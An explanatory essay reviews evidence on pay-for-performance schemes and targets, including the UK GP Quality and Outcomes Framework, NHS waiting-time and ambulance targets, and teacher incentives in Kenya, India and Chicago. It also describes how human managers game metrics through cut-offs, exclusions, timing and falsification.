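In June 2025, Ho and colleagues published a review that found 30 studies of what happened to care when the scheme introduced or withdrew a payment. Eleven had enough data to compare results with an earlier trend. The indicators were too varied for an average to be meaningful, so the review reports medians, which the table shows, again in percentage points above or below what earlier trends predicted. Simple processes are things a doctor can do in any consultation, such as taking blood pressure. Complex processes, such as screening the eyes of patients with diabetes, usually need a separate appointment.

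| Type of indicator | Rewarded: 1 year | Rewarded: 3 years | Never rewarded: 1 year | Never rewarded: 3 years | Payment withdrawn: 1 year | Payment withdrawn: 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | +6.1 | +0.7 | 0.0 | −1.9 | −10.7 | −12.8 |
| Simple processes | +5.8 | +0.6 | +0.3 | −4.3 | −16.0 | −18.0 |
| Complex processes | +24.3 | +10.1 | no data | no data | −36.6 | −46.1 |
| Intermediate outcomes | +2.6 | −0.7 | no data | no data | −8.0 | −12.7 |
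| Treatments and vaccines | +3.8 | +3.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −3.2 | −2.8 |

All 19 indicators in the never-rewarded columns come from the 2011 study by Doran and colleagues, so they don't independently confirm it. The nine unrewarded tests and checks in that study have a median of −4.3 at three years, exactly as in the table. Citing both papers as evidence of neglect therefore counts the same patients twice. The indicators also varied widely around the overall figure of −1.9, with the middle half running from −5.5 to +0.1.

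In the review, 74 of 83 rewarded indicators were above trend after one year, but only 40 of the 72 that could still be assessed were above trend after three years. Complex processes gained most and kept part of the gain. Intermediate outcomes, the closest of the four indicator types to a patient's health, gained little at first and nothing by the third year. Among treatments, the largest improvements were all for flu vaccination.

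Ceilings are a problem here as well, because the better a practice was already doing on an indicator, the less difference the payment made. For 11 indicators, the old trend would have passed 100 per cent by year three, so Ho and colleagues gave no three-year estimate for them. They acknowledge that the review may therefore understate the effect of the payments. Still, if rewarded care was hardly above trend by the third year, the scheme achieved little to offset any harm to unrewarded care.

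A few of the studies found that the scheme also improved some unrewarded care, with practices getting better at recording risk factors and advising people to stop smoking among patients for whom they earned nothing. This is the case of negative g in the worked example, where tasks help each other. Other studies suggest that rewarded and unrewarded care competed for doctors' time. Patients with rewarded conditions saw their doctor more often after 2004, while the number of consultations per patient across the whole practice did not change. If both findings hold for the same practices, other patients saw their doctor slightly less often.

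All 42 of Doran and colleagues' indicators are things that a computer can count, so their study could not detect losses in parts of general practice that a computer can't count. One of these is continuity, which means seeing the same doctor over time. In a survey that Ho and colleagues cite, patients reported slightly worse continuity after the scheme began. *A pay for performance scheme in primary care* (Khan, Rudoler and colleagues, 2020) combined 18 interview and observation studies of doctors, nurses and other practice staff. Most participants felt that the 2004 changes had harmed continuity and the habit of treating the patient as a whole person, though they also thought that basic care had become more systematic. These are impressions from people who had other reasons to dislike the scheme, such as losing control over their own work, but their view of continuity matches the patient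 survey.

### What happened when the payments stopped

The first large UK study of removing these payments found almost no change in performance, although removing a payment should reverse any change in behaviour it caused. Kontopantelis and colleagues followed eight indicators that the scheme dropped, two in 2006 and six in 2011, using the records of 644 practices and nearly 14 million patients. Five of the six indicators dropped in 2011 showed no significant change in the following year, and the sixth, cholesterol testing in heart disease, fell by 1.2 points. The researchers suggested that the NHS could move money from indicators near their ceiling to new ones without much harm.

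Later studies found large falls. Morales, Minchin and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives*, explain most of the difference from the 2014 study. For seven of the eight indicators in that study, practices still had a financial reason to do the work. The scheme had stopped paying doctors to measure blood pressure in patients with diabetes, for example, but it still paid them to control it, and a patient without a recent reading counted as a failure. Kontopantelis and colleagues had pointed this out and warned against generalising from their result. The scheme dropped 12 other indicators in England in 2014, and Minchin and colleagues (2018) found that recorded performance on all of them fell within a year.

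Remaining payments don't fully explain the 2014 study's results, however. The scheme stopped paying for flu vaccination in asthma in 2006, after new evidence cast doubt on its value. For about two-thirds of these patients, the practice couldn't earn money from vaccination some other way, because they were too young and had no other qualifying illness. Six years later, coverage was still between 78 and 79 per cent, so some habits seem to outlast the payment.

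The best evidence comes from Scotland, which abolished the scheme in April 2016 but kept collecting some of the data for three years. England kept the scheme, so it served as a comparison group. Morales and colleagues compared 16 indicators across nearly all practices in the two countries. A year after abolition, 12 of the 16 were significantly lower in Scotland than the comparison with England predicted, and after three years 10 were. The gap at three years was 40 points for having a care plan for patients with serious mental illness and 23 points for foot checks in diabetes. It was between 10 and 19 points for the blood pressure control indicators, and 5 points or less for blood sugar control in diabetes. Flu vaccination and drugs to prevent blood clots showed no significant difference.

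The order of these results suggests that much of the fall was in paperwork. A practice earned the payment for a care plan by ticking a box saying the plan existed, and had no reason to tick it once the payment stopped. Staff can also note a blood pressure reading in a free-text comment, which the scheme's software doesn't read. But prescriptions and laboratory results enter the record automatically, and the indicators based on them fell least. Morales and colleagues therefore conclude that ending the scheme probably had a small negative effect on the care itself. They don't rule out that some of the larger falls were real, since care plans and foot checks take time and are easy to put off.

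Similarly, some of the large gains for complex processes when payments began probably came from better recording. Neither the rise nor the fall is therefore a safe guide to how much care patients received.

Abolition was also a chance to test the multitask model directly. If payments had drawn effort away from unrewarded care, that care should have recovered in Scotland after 2016. Nobody knows if it did, because Scotland kept data only on indicators that the scheme had rewarded, as Daniel Morales said in the University of Dundee's press release about the study, *Ending GP performance pay linked to decline in quality of some care* (2023).

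In a smaller experiment in east London, the local health authorities in Tower Hamlets let practices leave the scheme without losing income if they joined a local one with fewer targets and more emphasis on the whole patient. *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework* (Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford, 2024) reports that 29 of the 36 practices left. Their scores on the national indicators fell slightly, even on some that the local scheme still rewarded. On reviews of newly diagnosed cancer patients, they scored 80 per cent, against 97 per cent for the practices that stayed. But the practices that stayed had excluded more patients from the count. When excluded patients were included, the figures were 63 per cent for the practices that left and 62 per cent for those that stayed. This evidence is only suggestive, because the practices chose whether to leave and the comparison covers a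 single year.

### Did patients become healthier?

The most favourable result concerns emergency hospital admissions, some of which good primary care can prevent, such as those for badly controlled diabetes. One national study in Ho and colleagues' review compared potentially preventable admissions for conditions in the scheme with unrelated admissions. Allowing for earlier trends, the potentially preventable admissions were 2.7 per cent lower in the first year and 7.7 per cent lower by the third.

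This effect is large, and it is surprising given the other results, because it grew over the same years that rewarded care was falling back towards its old trend. Better care may take time to prevent an emergency. The effect may also have had another cause, since the scheme was not the only policy of the period aimed at reducing these admissions.

The evidence on deaths is weaker still. Ryan, Krinsky and colleagues (2016) compared the UK with other rich countries that had no such scheme in *Long-term evidence for the effect of pay-for-performance in primary care on mortality*. UK death rates were already following a different path from those elsewhere before 2004, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. The researchers instead built a "synthetic UK", a weighted mix of countries (about a quarter Ireland, with smaller shares of the United States, Australia and others). Its death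 rates had closely matched the UK's before 2004, and they checked whether the two separated afterwards.

For the diseases that the scheme targeted, the UK had 3.7 fewer deaths a year per 100,000 people under 75 than the synthetic UK, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 8.2 fewer to 0.8 more. The average UK rate over the whole period was about 121, so the estimate is a fall of roughly 3 per cent, and the most optimistic end of the interval is a fall of about 7 per cent. The study is compatible with no benefit, or with a modest one that would still have saved many lives. Deaths from all other causes were 11.6 per 100,000 higher than in the synthetic UK, but this is weak evidence that neglect of unrewarded care caused deaths. The interval was very wide, from 3.9 fewer to 27.1 more, and Ryan and colleagues included these deaths as a check because they did not expect the scheme to affect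 them much.

The results depended heavily on the method. A simple comparison with all the other countries showed 12.8 fewer deaths per 100,000 from the targeted diseases, a highly significant difference that would have made the scheme look very successful. It also showed a significant rise in deaths from all other causes.

Researchers have also compared practices within England. Their summary of one such study, the University of Manchester's *Can performance pay in primary care reduce mortality* (2015), reports that practices with higher scores did not have lower death rates from the main rewarded conditions. One reason they give is that many indicators paid for a process rather than a result. For example, a practice earned money for recording that a patient smoked and offering help, whether or not the patient stopped.

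The payments also did not closely match how much good the work would do. Fleetcroft and colleagues found estimates of health benefit for 28 indicators, which accounted for 41 per cent of the clinical payments, but no statistically significant link between benefit and payment. In 2004, for example, prescribing beta blockers (drugs that slow the heart) to patients with heart disease had about three-quarters of the expected benefit of treating high blood pressure, measured in years of healthy life. A practice could earn at most £525 for it, an eighth of the £4,200 available for treating high blood pressure.

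There can be good reasons for such a gap, because treating high blood pressure involves far more patients and visits, and the payment had to cover that work. The statistical test is also weak, because only nine of the 2004 indicators had estimates in years of healthy life. Among those nine, larger benefits tended to go with larger payments (a rank correlation of 0.43), but with so few indicators, a real link of that strength would usually not be statistically significant.

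## How do people raise a score without raising the outcome?

Some of the British doctors' gains came from recording care they already gave. People can also do just enough to pass a cut-off, hold back so that next year's target stays low, change which cases count, choose when to report, or falsify the result. All of these leave traces in the data, but a trace alone rarely proves gaming, because honest people can leave most of the same traces.

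### Stopping at the cut-off

When a reward depends on reaching a fixed cut-off, a result just above it earns as much as a far better one. People slightly below the cut-off have a strong reason to improve, while those well above it can relax and those far below it may give up. Results then cluster on the passing side of the cut-off, a pattern called a threshold effect.

From 1996, English ambulance services had a target to reach 75 per cent of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 1999–2000 some managed only 40 per cent. The target then became one of the most important for their star ratings, and by the end of 2002–03 even the worst service reported nearly 70 per cent. But Bevan and Hood report that inspectors found evidence that a third of the services had "corrected" some response times to bring them under eight minutes.

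In uncorrected ambulance records, the number of calls declines fairly steadily as response times get longer. The corrected records had a spike at eight minutes, which suggests that staff had changed times of eight to nine minutes to meet the eight-minute target. Rounding can also cause a spike, but it would normally cause others at seven and nine minutes. A dispatcher who hurries a crew with a minute to spare would cause a spike too, but that benefits the patient. To tell these explanations apart, an auditor needs a second record of when the ambulance arrived.

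The services also had some freedom over what they measured. The share of emergency calls they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent, and the rules were ambiguous about when to start timing a response. Some services allegedly moved depots from the countryside into towns. If so, this was effort diversion, because ambulances would have reached people in towns sooner and people in rural areas later.

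Whole hospitals' results show the same crowding around a later NHS target. Since 2012, the target has been for at least 92 per cent of patients on a hospital's waiting list to have waited less than 18 weeks. *Unintended consequences of the 18-week referral to treatment standard in NHS England* (Quinn, Bird and colleagues, 2023) examined monthly figures from January 2016 to September 2021 for about 130 hospital trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals. If nobody reacted to the target, the number of results at each percentage should change smoothly around 92. The researchers fitted one curve to the results below 92 per cent and another to those above, then tested whether the curves met at 92.

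In every financial year from 2015–16 to 2019–20, the distribution of trusts' scores had a large spike at the target and a sharp drop after it, far too big to be chance. During the pandemic, the typical trust's score fell to 64 per cent, almost no trusts could reach the target, and the spike disappeared. Trusts could at first lose up to 2.5 per cent of their healthcare income for missing the target, but fines don't fully explain the spike, because it remained after the NHS dropped them in 2017–18. Quinn and colleagues suspect that hospitals wanted to avoid looking worse than their peers.

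The spike shows that hospitals responded to the target, but Quinn and colleagues had only the totals, so they couldn't tell how. A trust at 91 per cent may have worked harder and treated more people, which was the target's purpose. It may have chosen patients by their effect on the figure, or altered the figure.

Choosing patients this way could do harm even if the records are honest. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 people on its list, 80 of whom have waited more than 18 weeks, so it exactly meets the 92 per cent target. Treating one of those 80 would raise its score to 92.1 per cent, but treating an urgent patient who joined the list last week would lower it to 91.99 per cent, and the hospital would miss the target.

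Patients who have already waited more than 18 weeks count against the hospital at the end of every month until their treatment starts, so Quinn and colleagues go too far when they say that the target gives hospitals no encouragement to treat them. But treating someone who has waited 19 weeks improves the score as much as treating someone who has waited 50. Once the hospital has reached 92 per cent, the target gives it no reason to treat more of either. In *Targets*, an editorial on the study, Edwards and Black add that hospitals doing better than the target may let their performance slip back to it.

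### Holding back

The ratchet effect gives managers a reason to keep a score down. If this year's result sets next year's target, doing very well now makes the job harder later. Soviet planners set factory targets this way, and Bevan and Hood quote the economist Alec Nove on the result: "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent".

Suppose a factory can make 125 units, its plan is 100, and the manager earns a bonus for meeting the plan. If the factory makes 125, next year's plan may also be 125, and the manager will lose the bonus if one machine breaks. If it makes 105, the bonus is safe for years. The reported output is accurate, but the planners never learn that the factory could have made another 20 units.

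Managers who hold back output to keep their next target low produce a long run of results slightly above target. A factory would show the same pattern if its capacity grew slowly and its planner judged that capacity well. Managers who are about to leave offer a better test, because they won't have to meet the next target. If output jumps in their last year, they were probably holding back before, although they could also be running the machines too hard and leaving their successor with worn-out equipment.

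Bevan and Hood cite a study that found clear ratchet effects in NHS cost targets in the 1990s, but they give no figures. They also point out that the remedies for the ratchet effect and the threshold effect conflict. Setting the same target for every organisation removes the reason to hold back, because an organisation's results don't affect its own target, but it encourages crowding at the cut-off. Basing each organisation's target on its past results discourages crowding but gives organisations a reason to hold back.

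### Changing who counts

Many metrics are percentages, which rise when failures are excluded from the count. Under the British doctors' scheme, practices could exclude patients for whom a target was unsuitable. *Doctor Behaviour Under a Pay for Performance Contract*, by the economists Gravelle, Sutton and Ma, explains how practices could misuse this right.

In 2004, the rate for high blood pressure was about £93 for each percentage point between 25 and 70 per cent, so a practice that met the target for 60 of 100 patients would earn about £3,255. If it excluded 10 of the 40 patients who missed the target, its score would rise to 60 out of 90, or 67 per cent, and it would earn about £620 more without treating any more patients. A practice already above 70 per cent would gain nothing by doing this.

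Gravelle, Sutton and Ma therefore test whether the money at stake affects exclusions and the number of patients a practice records as having the condition. A practice below the upper limit could earn more by recording fewer such patients, and a practice above it by recording more.

If low-scoring practices exclude more patients, the reason may be that their patients are frailer and the treatment really is unsuitable for more of them. It would be more suspicious if a practice stopped excluding patients once it had passed the limit.

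The overall exclusion rates suggest that gaming of the scheme was not widespread. Doctors excluded only about 3 per cent of patients from indicators for tests and checks, so even if every exclusion was improper, a practice that tested 90 per cent of its patients could have raised its score only to about 93 per cent. The figure for treatment was 13 per cent, which leaves more room for abuse. But doctors are also more likely to have a good reason for excluding patients from treatment indicators, because some patients can't tolerate a particular drug, while almost anyone can have their blood pressure taken.

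A low average exclusion rate can hide high rates for particular indicators, such as cancer reviews in Tower Hamlets. The figures there don't show how many of the exclusions were justified.

Doctors could also remove a patient from the targets by changing the diagnosis. In April 2006 the scheme began paying for the care of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of a stroke. If a doctor records the condition as "resolved", the practice no longer has to meet the targets for that patient. If the doctor is wrong, the patient may go without drugs that prevent strokes.

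Researchers followed 251,526 UK adults with the condition, and doctors recorded it as resolved in 14,674 of them. When the payments began, the monthly rate of such records jumped by about 1.5 per 1,000 patients in England and Northern Ireland and by 0.8 in Scotland. This might be gaming, or it might be a clean-up, because practices now had a reason to check old lists and remove people who no longer had the condition. The rate then drifted down in all three countries, which fits a clean-up slightly better.

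Scotland withdrew the payments in 2016, which could have helped show whether the original increase came from gaming, since gaming should stop when it is no longer rewarded. The researchers found no significant change. But the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a fall of 3.2 per 1,000 to a rise of 2.4, so the original increase could have reversed completely without their detecting it.

Selection can also happen before anyone enters the figures. When surgeons' death rates become public, some surgeons reportedly grow reluctant to operate on high-risk patients, who may have the most to gain. At a death rate of about 2 per cent, a surgeon who does 100 operations a year can expect two deaths. A third death would raise the published rate by half. Bevan and Hood call the evidence of this reluctance anecdotal. A surgeon who declines a risky case may simply believe that the operation is a bad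 idea.

### Choosing when to report

Under the Job Training Partnership Act, the US government funded local agencies to train people for work. An agency could earn extra money if enough of its trainees had a job on the day it recorded their exit from the programme. In the scheme's first decade, an agency could wait up to 90 days after training ended to record that exit. It could therefore record trainees with jobs at once and delay recording the others until they found work or the 90 days ran out.

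Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, examined how agencies used this freedom. Their later chapter in *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011) reports that agencies raised the recorded employment rate from 47.0 to 58.3 per cent by timing exits, without breaking the rules or recording any false jobs.

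Agencies faced a second choice at the end of the financial year, when each had some recent trainees who were still unemployed. Suppose the standard is 60 per cent, and an agency has recorded 100 exits and has 20 unemployed trainees whose exits it has not yet recorded. The table shows its best choice in three situations.

| Employed among the first 100 | Waiting trainees to record now | Final rate | Result |
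|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | all 20 | 62.5% | still passes |
| 66 | 10 | 60% | just passes |
| 55 | all 20 | 45.8% | fails anyway |

An agency comfortably above the standard can afford to record all its unemployed trainees now. One only a little above it should record as many as it can while still passing. One that has already failed should record them all, so that none carry over into the next year. Courty and Marschke found that, towards the end of the year, agencies doing either very well or very badly against the standard did record their unemployed trainees sooner.

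The year-end pattern is more convincing evidence of gaming than a spike at a cut-off. Staff may delay an exit because they are still helping the person to find work, but it is hard to see why that help should depend on how far the agency is from its standard.

If this kind of timing raised every agency's score by 11 points, the government could undo the effect by raising the standard by 11 points. But it would first have to know about the timing, and the higher standard would be unfair if some agencies did it more than others. Courty and Marschke call such behaviour "accounting manipulation" when it uses up no resources, and reserve "gaming" for behaviour that does.

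Courty and Marschke argue that the agencies' manipulation of timing was wasteful. Training raised people's earnings less at agencies that manipulated the timing more, but this could be because badly run agencies both train people worse and manipulate more. There is better evidence for their explanation from June, the last month of the programme year, when agencies were more likely to cut training short and people who received training gained less from it. Courty and Marschke think staff were spending time on the year-end figures that they would otherwise have spent on training.

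The government later switched to measuring employment three months after exit. This made timing less useful, but some evidence suggests that agencies turned to short-term help, such as transport allowances that kept people in work until the day of the check.

English hospitals manipulated timing as well. Doctors surveyed by the British Medical Association said hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring emergency waiting times. Some hospitals kept patients in queues of ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within the four-hour limit. This made the official wait shorter than the real one and kept those ambulances from answering other calls.

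### Falsifying the result

In Chicago, pupils marked their answers to a multiple-choice test on sheets. School staff then erased stray marks and darkened faint ones, which gave them a chance to change answers. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt estimated how many staff did this or cheated in other ways, such as giving pupils the answers. They used every answer that pupils gave from 1993 to 2000, in more than 40,000 classes.

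Jacob and Levitt looked for two signs that a teacher had changed pupils' answers. One was a large rise in a class's scores followed by a very small rise, or a fall, the next year. Pupils keep most of what they learn, so a gain that disappears suggests cheating. They ranked each class's gain against other classes' gains on a scale from 0 to 1, then added the square of that rank to the square of one minus the next year's rank. A class that ranks at 0.5 in both years scores 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. A class that ranks at 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next scores 0.95² + 0.90² = 1.71, close to the maximum of 2.

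The other sign was a suspicious pattern of answers, which they measured in four ways:

- an unlikely block of identical answers from several pupils to consecutive questions
- unusually similar answers across the whole test
- answers that were far more alike on some questions than on others
- pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong

Unusual score changes and suspiciously similar answers can each occur without cheating. Scores rise and fall by luck, and a class whose teacher spent a month on fractions will give similar answers about fractions. In ordinary classes the two signs were only weakly related, but among the classes with the most suspicious answers, unusual score changes suddenly became much more common. Jacob and Levitt projected the weak relationship from the less suspicious classes to the most suspicious ones and treated the excess as cheating.

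On this estimate, staff cheated on any given test in 1.1 to 2.1 per cent of classes, depending on the researchers' threshold for "suspicious". They cheated on at least one of the year's four tests in 3.4 to 5.6 per cent of classes. The estimate doesn't prove that any particular teacher cheated.

The method assumes that, without cheating, the link between the two signs would have stayed weak even in the most suspicious classes. As a check, Jacob and Levitt shuffled real pupils into imaginary classes, and the method found no cheating in them. This shows that the arithmetic doesn't create false cases, but it can't rule out an honest teaching habit that produces both signs, because shuffling also splits up pupils who shared a teacher.

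A retest gives much better evidence of cheating. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes how the Chicago schools retested more than 100 classes in spring 2002, under conditions that prevented teachers from cheating. Scores fell sharply in the classes that Jacob and Levitt's method had flagged for likely cheating, while classes it had not flagged kept their gains.

The true rate of cheating was probably higher than the estimate. Jacob and Levitt tested their detection method by altering answers themselves. It detected less than 60 per cent of cases in which they had corrected six answers for half the class, and 4 per cent of cases in which they had corrected three answers for a quarter of the class.

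They also left out a milder practice that seemed to be common. In many classes, nearly every pupil's test ended with a long run of the same letter, as if the teacher had filled in the blanks. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so filling in a blank could only help the pupil's score. A teacher could say that the pupils had followed advice to guess "C" when they ran out of time.

### Who games, and when?

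Bevan and Hood divide the people who provide a public service into four types by motive.

1. "Saints" report their own failures. In 2000 a London hospital, St George's, twice drew attention to poor results in its heart and lung transplant programme and suspended the work itself.
2. "Honest triers" don't advertise their failures but don't disguise them either. Their example is the Bristol Royal Infirmary, which in the 1990s had very high death rates in children's heart surgery and made no attempt to conceal them.
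3. "Reactive gamers" broadly share the government's goals, but game the targets when they have a reason and an opportunity.
4. "Rational maniacs" don't share the goals and manipulate data to hide what they are doing. The example is Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients.

Shipman is an odd example because he was hiding murders, not trying to meet a target. For judging a system of targets, the important distinction is between honest triers and reactive gamers, two groups that want much the same things for patients.

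Bevan and Hood argue that targets lead honest managers, who see others game and get better ratings, to start gaming as well. Bevan and Hood compare this to Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. Their evidence can't establish that targets have this effect, because they have no reliable count of gamers at any one time, let alone counts from before and after the targets began.

The Chicago data support part of the argument. In 1996 new school leadership made test scores matter much more, particularly for low-achieving pupils. Cheating then rose sharply in low-achieving classes but not in the others. It was also rarer where it was harder, as in mixed-grade classes that took two different exams at once, and where there was less to gain, as in classes with many pupils whose scores didn't count officially.

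More staff cheated when they had more to gain from it, but it is less clear whether they learned it from colleagues. Cheating clustered within schools, which could mean that it spread from teacher to teacher, that one administrator altered the answers of several classes, or that every teacher in the school was under the same pressure. Jacob and Levitt had no data that identified individual teachers, so they couldn't track whether an honest teacher later began to cheat.

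The people who should catch gaming may also prefer not to find it. Soviet supervisors depended on the same indicators as the factories they oversaw, and tolerated or even encouraged gaming. Bevan and Hood suggest that British ministers may also have avoided looking too closely. Auditors spot-checked waiting-time data at 41 NHS trusts in 2002 and found errors at 19, but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three.

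## Do other payment schemes and targets show the same pattern?

The main study of the British doctors' scheme had no comparison group, but some other schemes provide one. In trials in Kenya and India, schools were randomly chosen to be eligible for rewards, and England punished hospitals for long waits while Wales did not. Rewarded metrics improved in nearly all the cases below. Unrewarded outcomes mostly stayed level or improved more slowly, and clear falls are hard to find. The most favourable case is a target for English emergency departments, which probably saved lives even though some hospitals gamed it.

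### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

In 1998 and 1999 a Dutch charity, International Child Support, offered prizes to teachers in western Kenya whose pupils did well in district exams. The charity picked 50 primary schools at random from a list of 100 low-scoring ones, and the other 50 served as a comparison group. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied the results.

The charity ranked the schools by the average score of their pupils in grades 4 to 8, and gave some prizes for high scores and others for improvement. In the 24 winning schools, every teacher of those grades got a prize worth between 21 and 43 per cent of a typical monthly salary. The prizes ranged from bed linen and a blanket to a suit.

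A school can raise its average by keeping weak pupils away from the exam, so the charity gave absent pupils very low marks. A pupil who missed a multiple-choice paper got 15 out of 100, when guessing would probably have earned about 25.

The charity also set a free exam that didn't count towards the prizes. Observers made surprise visits to see whether teachers were at school, because teachers in the area were absent about 20 per cent of the time. The table shows how the prize schools differed from the others in the second year, when teachers understood the scheme better. Exam results are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out pupils' scores are. A gain of 0.1 SD would move a middle-ranked pupil past about 4 per cent of the others.

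| Outcome in year 2 | Did it affect the prizes? | Difference in prize schools | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the prize formula | yes | +0.22 SD | yes |
| Pupils who sat the district exam | yes | +7.0 points | yes |
| District exam scores | yes | +0.14 SD | borderline |
| Scores on the charity's exam | no | −0.02 SD | no |
| Pupils who dropped out | indirectly | −0.8 points | no |
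| Teachers present on surprise visits | no | +0.2 points | no |
| Pupils given homework the day before | no | −0.8 points | no |
| Exam preparation sessions offered | no | +7.4 points | yes |

About two-thirds of the rise in scores under the prize formula came from pupils who would otherwise have missed the exam. An absent pupil counted as scoring about 13 marks on average across the seven subjects, while pupils who sat the exam averaged 38. Having 7 more pupils in every 100 sit the exam therefore raised the school's average by about 1.8 marks. Higher scores among the 59 per cent of pupils who sat the exam added about 1 mark.

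The charity had hoped that giving absent pupils low marks would encourage schools to prevent drop-out, but the drop-out rate hardly moved. Teachers instead got more of their enrolled pupils to sit the exam, for a fee of about $2 each. This was mild gaming, since it raised the score without pupils learning more. The pupils may still have benefited a little, because the district exam is practice for the national exam that decides who gets into secondary school.

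In the Kenyan trial, the difference between the rewarded district exam and the charity's exam was not statistically significant, as Glewwe and colleagues point out. The trial is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds when people cite it as a case where scores rose on the rewarded exam and not on the other. The figures for the charity's exam are compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.14 SD to a gain of about 0.11 SD, which would be nearly as large as the gain on the district exam.

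The timing does suggest that pupils were learning exam technique. In the first year the charity's exam was multiple-choice, like the district exam, and the estimated gain on each was about 0.05 SD. In the second year the charity switched mainly to fill-in-the-blank questions, and the gain on its exam disappeared. On its English paper, pupils in the prize schools also improved more on hard multiple-choice questions than on the others, though there were only four of these.

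None of this amounts to neglect. Teachers came to school as often as before, and their pupils reported getting as much homework, though three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more. Glewwe and colleagues note that the broader measures might have fallen if narrow and broad skills had competed for teachers' effort, but they saw no sign of this. The prizes mostly failed to produce lasting benefits. A year after they ended, the prize schools were no longer ahead on the formula.

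### A better result in India

Muralidharan and Sundararaman ran a randomised trial in India that also paid teachers for gains in test scores. Glewwe and colleagues compare its 2009 results with their own from Kenya. In both countries, scores rose and teachers held more exam preparation sessions but didn't come to school more often.

The untracked outcomes were different. Indian pupils also improved on questions in an unfamiliar format, which the researchers wrote to test understanding of the concepts, and in subjects that earned their teachers nothing. In the multitask model, this happens when tasks help each other. For example, a child who reads better can learn more from a science textbook.

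Glewwe and colleagues were cautious about this result. Some of the questions were multiple-choice, so exam technique could have raised scores even in subjects the scheme did not reward. The Indian programme was also still running when they wrote, and they thought results from after it ended would show more clearly whether pupils had really learned more.

If the gains were real, the design of the reward may explain why India did better. The Kenyan prizes depended on a whole school's average, so one teacher's hard work made little difference to their chance of winning. The easiest response was to get more pupils into the exam hall. Glewwe and colleagues suggest that a strong reward for each teacher's own results might make it worthwhile for teachers to change how they teach. They also mention differences in teacher training and in how the two trials measured learning, but can't tell which of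 these mattered.

This explanation conflicts with the common advice to keep rewards small when a metric is incomplete. A small reward may be enough to encourage teachers to use easy tricks but not enough to motivate the harder work of teaching better.

### Chicago makes one test matter

Chicago's school district put teachers under much more pressure. From 1996–97 it judged schools and pupils by a single multiple-choice exam, the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. A school went on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of its pupils reached the national norm in reading, and its staff could lose their jobs if results didn't improve. Pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades had to reach a minimum score in reading and maths. Those who failed went to summer school, and if they failed again they repeated the year, as about a fifth of third graders did in 1997.

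Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, compared Chicago with other large Midwestern cities and with other urban districts in Illinois, none of which had a similar policy. Scores in Chicago and the comparison areas moved closely together from 1993 to 1996. Chicago's scores then rose above the rest by about 0.35 SD in maths and 0.25 SD in reading. He estimates that cheating by teachers explains very little of this difference.

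Jacob then looked for the same gains on the Illinois state exam, which pupils also took but which did not count under the Chicago policy. Chicago's scores on it were rising before 1997 and kept rising afterwards, but in the third and sixth grades they rose no faster than before. After allowing for earlier trends, he estimates that the policy slightly lowered state exam scores.

The answers to individual questions help explain the difference. On the Iowa maths test, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points for basic skills such as arithmetic, and by 1.7 points for complex ones such as estimation and interpreting data. Pupils became much better at calculating with fractions, but hardly any better at word problems with several steps. The state exam had fewer plain calculation questions, so teachers seem to have concentrated on the skills the Iowa test covered most.

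Reading scores improved about equally across all types of question, but the gains were larger towards the end of the test. Correct answers rose by 3.6 points in the first fifth of the test and by 6.7 points in the last fifth. Jacob infers that pupils were trying harder and giving up less. Gains from extra effort don't mean that pupils read better, but they don't involve deceit or neglect. The old scores may have been too low because pupils had little reason to finish the test.

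Jacob also found that scores rose in science and social studies, which did not count, but the gains in maths and reading were two to four times larger. Low-achieving pupils gained less in science and social studies than their classmates. These results fit a shift of time towards the rewarded subjects, particularly for the weakest pupils. But maths and reading would also improve faster than the other subjects if the policy only added effort to them.

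There are two reasons to doubt that the policy harmed pupils' general skills. First, schools had been under pressure to raise their scores on the state exam until about 1995, because newspapers compared schools by those scores and the state used them to put weak schools on a watch list. That pressure may partly explain the earlier rise in scores, in which case the earlier trend is too demanding a standard. Second, Illinois replaced the exam in 1999, so Jacob could follow it for only two years of the policy, while the gains on the Iowa test kept growing until 2000.

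The third reason is that the significant falls in state exam scores were in Chicago's highest-achieving schools, which had little to fear from probation. Jacob found no significant change in the schools at greatest risk, where scores should have fallen most if fear of probation had drawn effort away from general skills.

Some schools also changed which pupils' scores counted. The share of pupils in special education rose from 11.6 to 13.9 per cent, and many of these pupils' scores didn't count towards their school's result. Some of the pupils may have needed the extra help.

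In Kentucky, as in Chicago, gains were larger on the rewarded test. According to a study that Glewwe and colleagues cite, a scheme that rewarded teachers raised scores on that test by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations, but had a much smaller effect on a separate test.

### Pupils far from the pass mark

A reward can also lead teachers to favour some pupils over others. The Kenyan charity used an average, in which every pupil's marks counted equally. Chicago instead counted how many pupils in a school reached the national norm, so a teacher could help a pupil a great deal without improving the school's result.

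Suppose a teacher has ten spare hours, which would raise any one pupil's score by 5 marks, and the pass mark is 50. If the school is judged on its average score, it makes no difference to the result which pupil gets the hours. If it is judged on the number of passes, the hours improve its result only if they go to a pupil with at least 45 marks but fewer than 50, because a pupil with 20 would still fail and one with 80 would pass anyway.

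Jacob found some of this pattern in Chicago. Pupils who had earlier scored between the 10th and 50th percentiles nationally gained more than classmates who had scored lower or higher. The policy used a cut-off at roughly the 20th percentile for moving pupils up a grade and another at the 50th for the school's probation result.

The differences between schools were larger, however. In sixth-grade maths, pupils in the lowest-achieving schools gained about 0.16 SD more than similar pupils in the highest-achieving ones. This suggests that schools mostly made changes that would help many pupils at once, perhaps a new curriculum or more time for maths.

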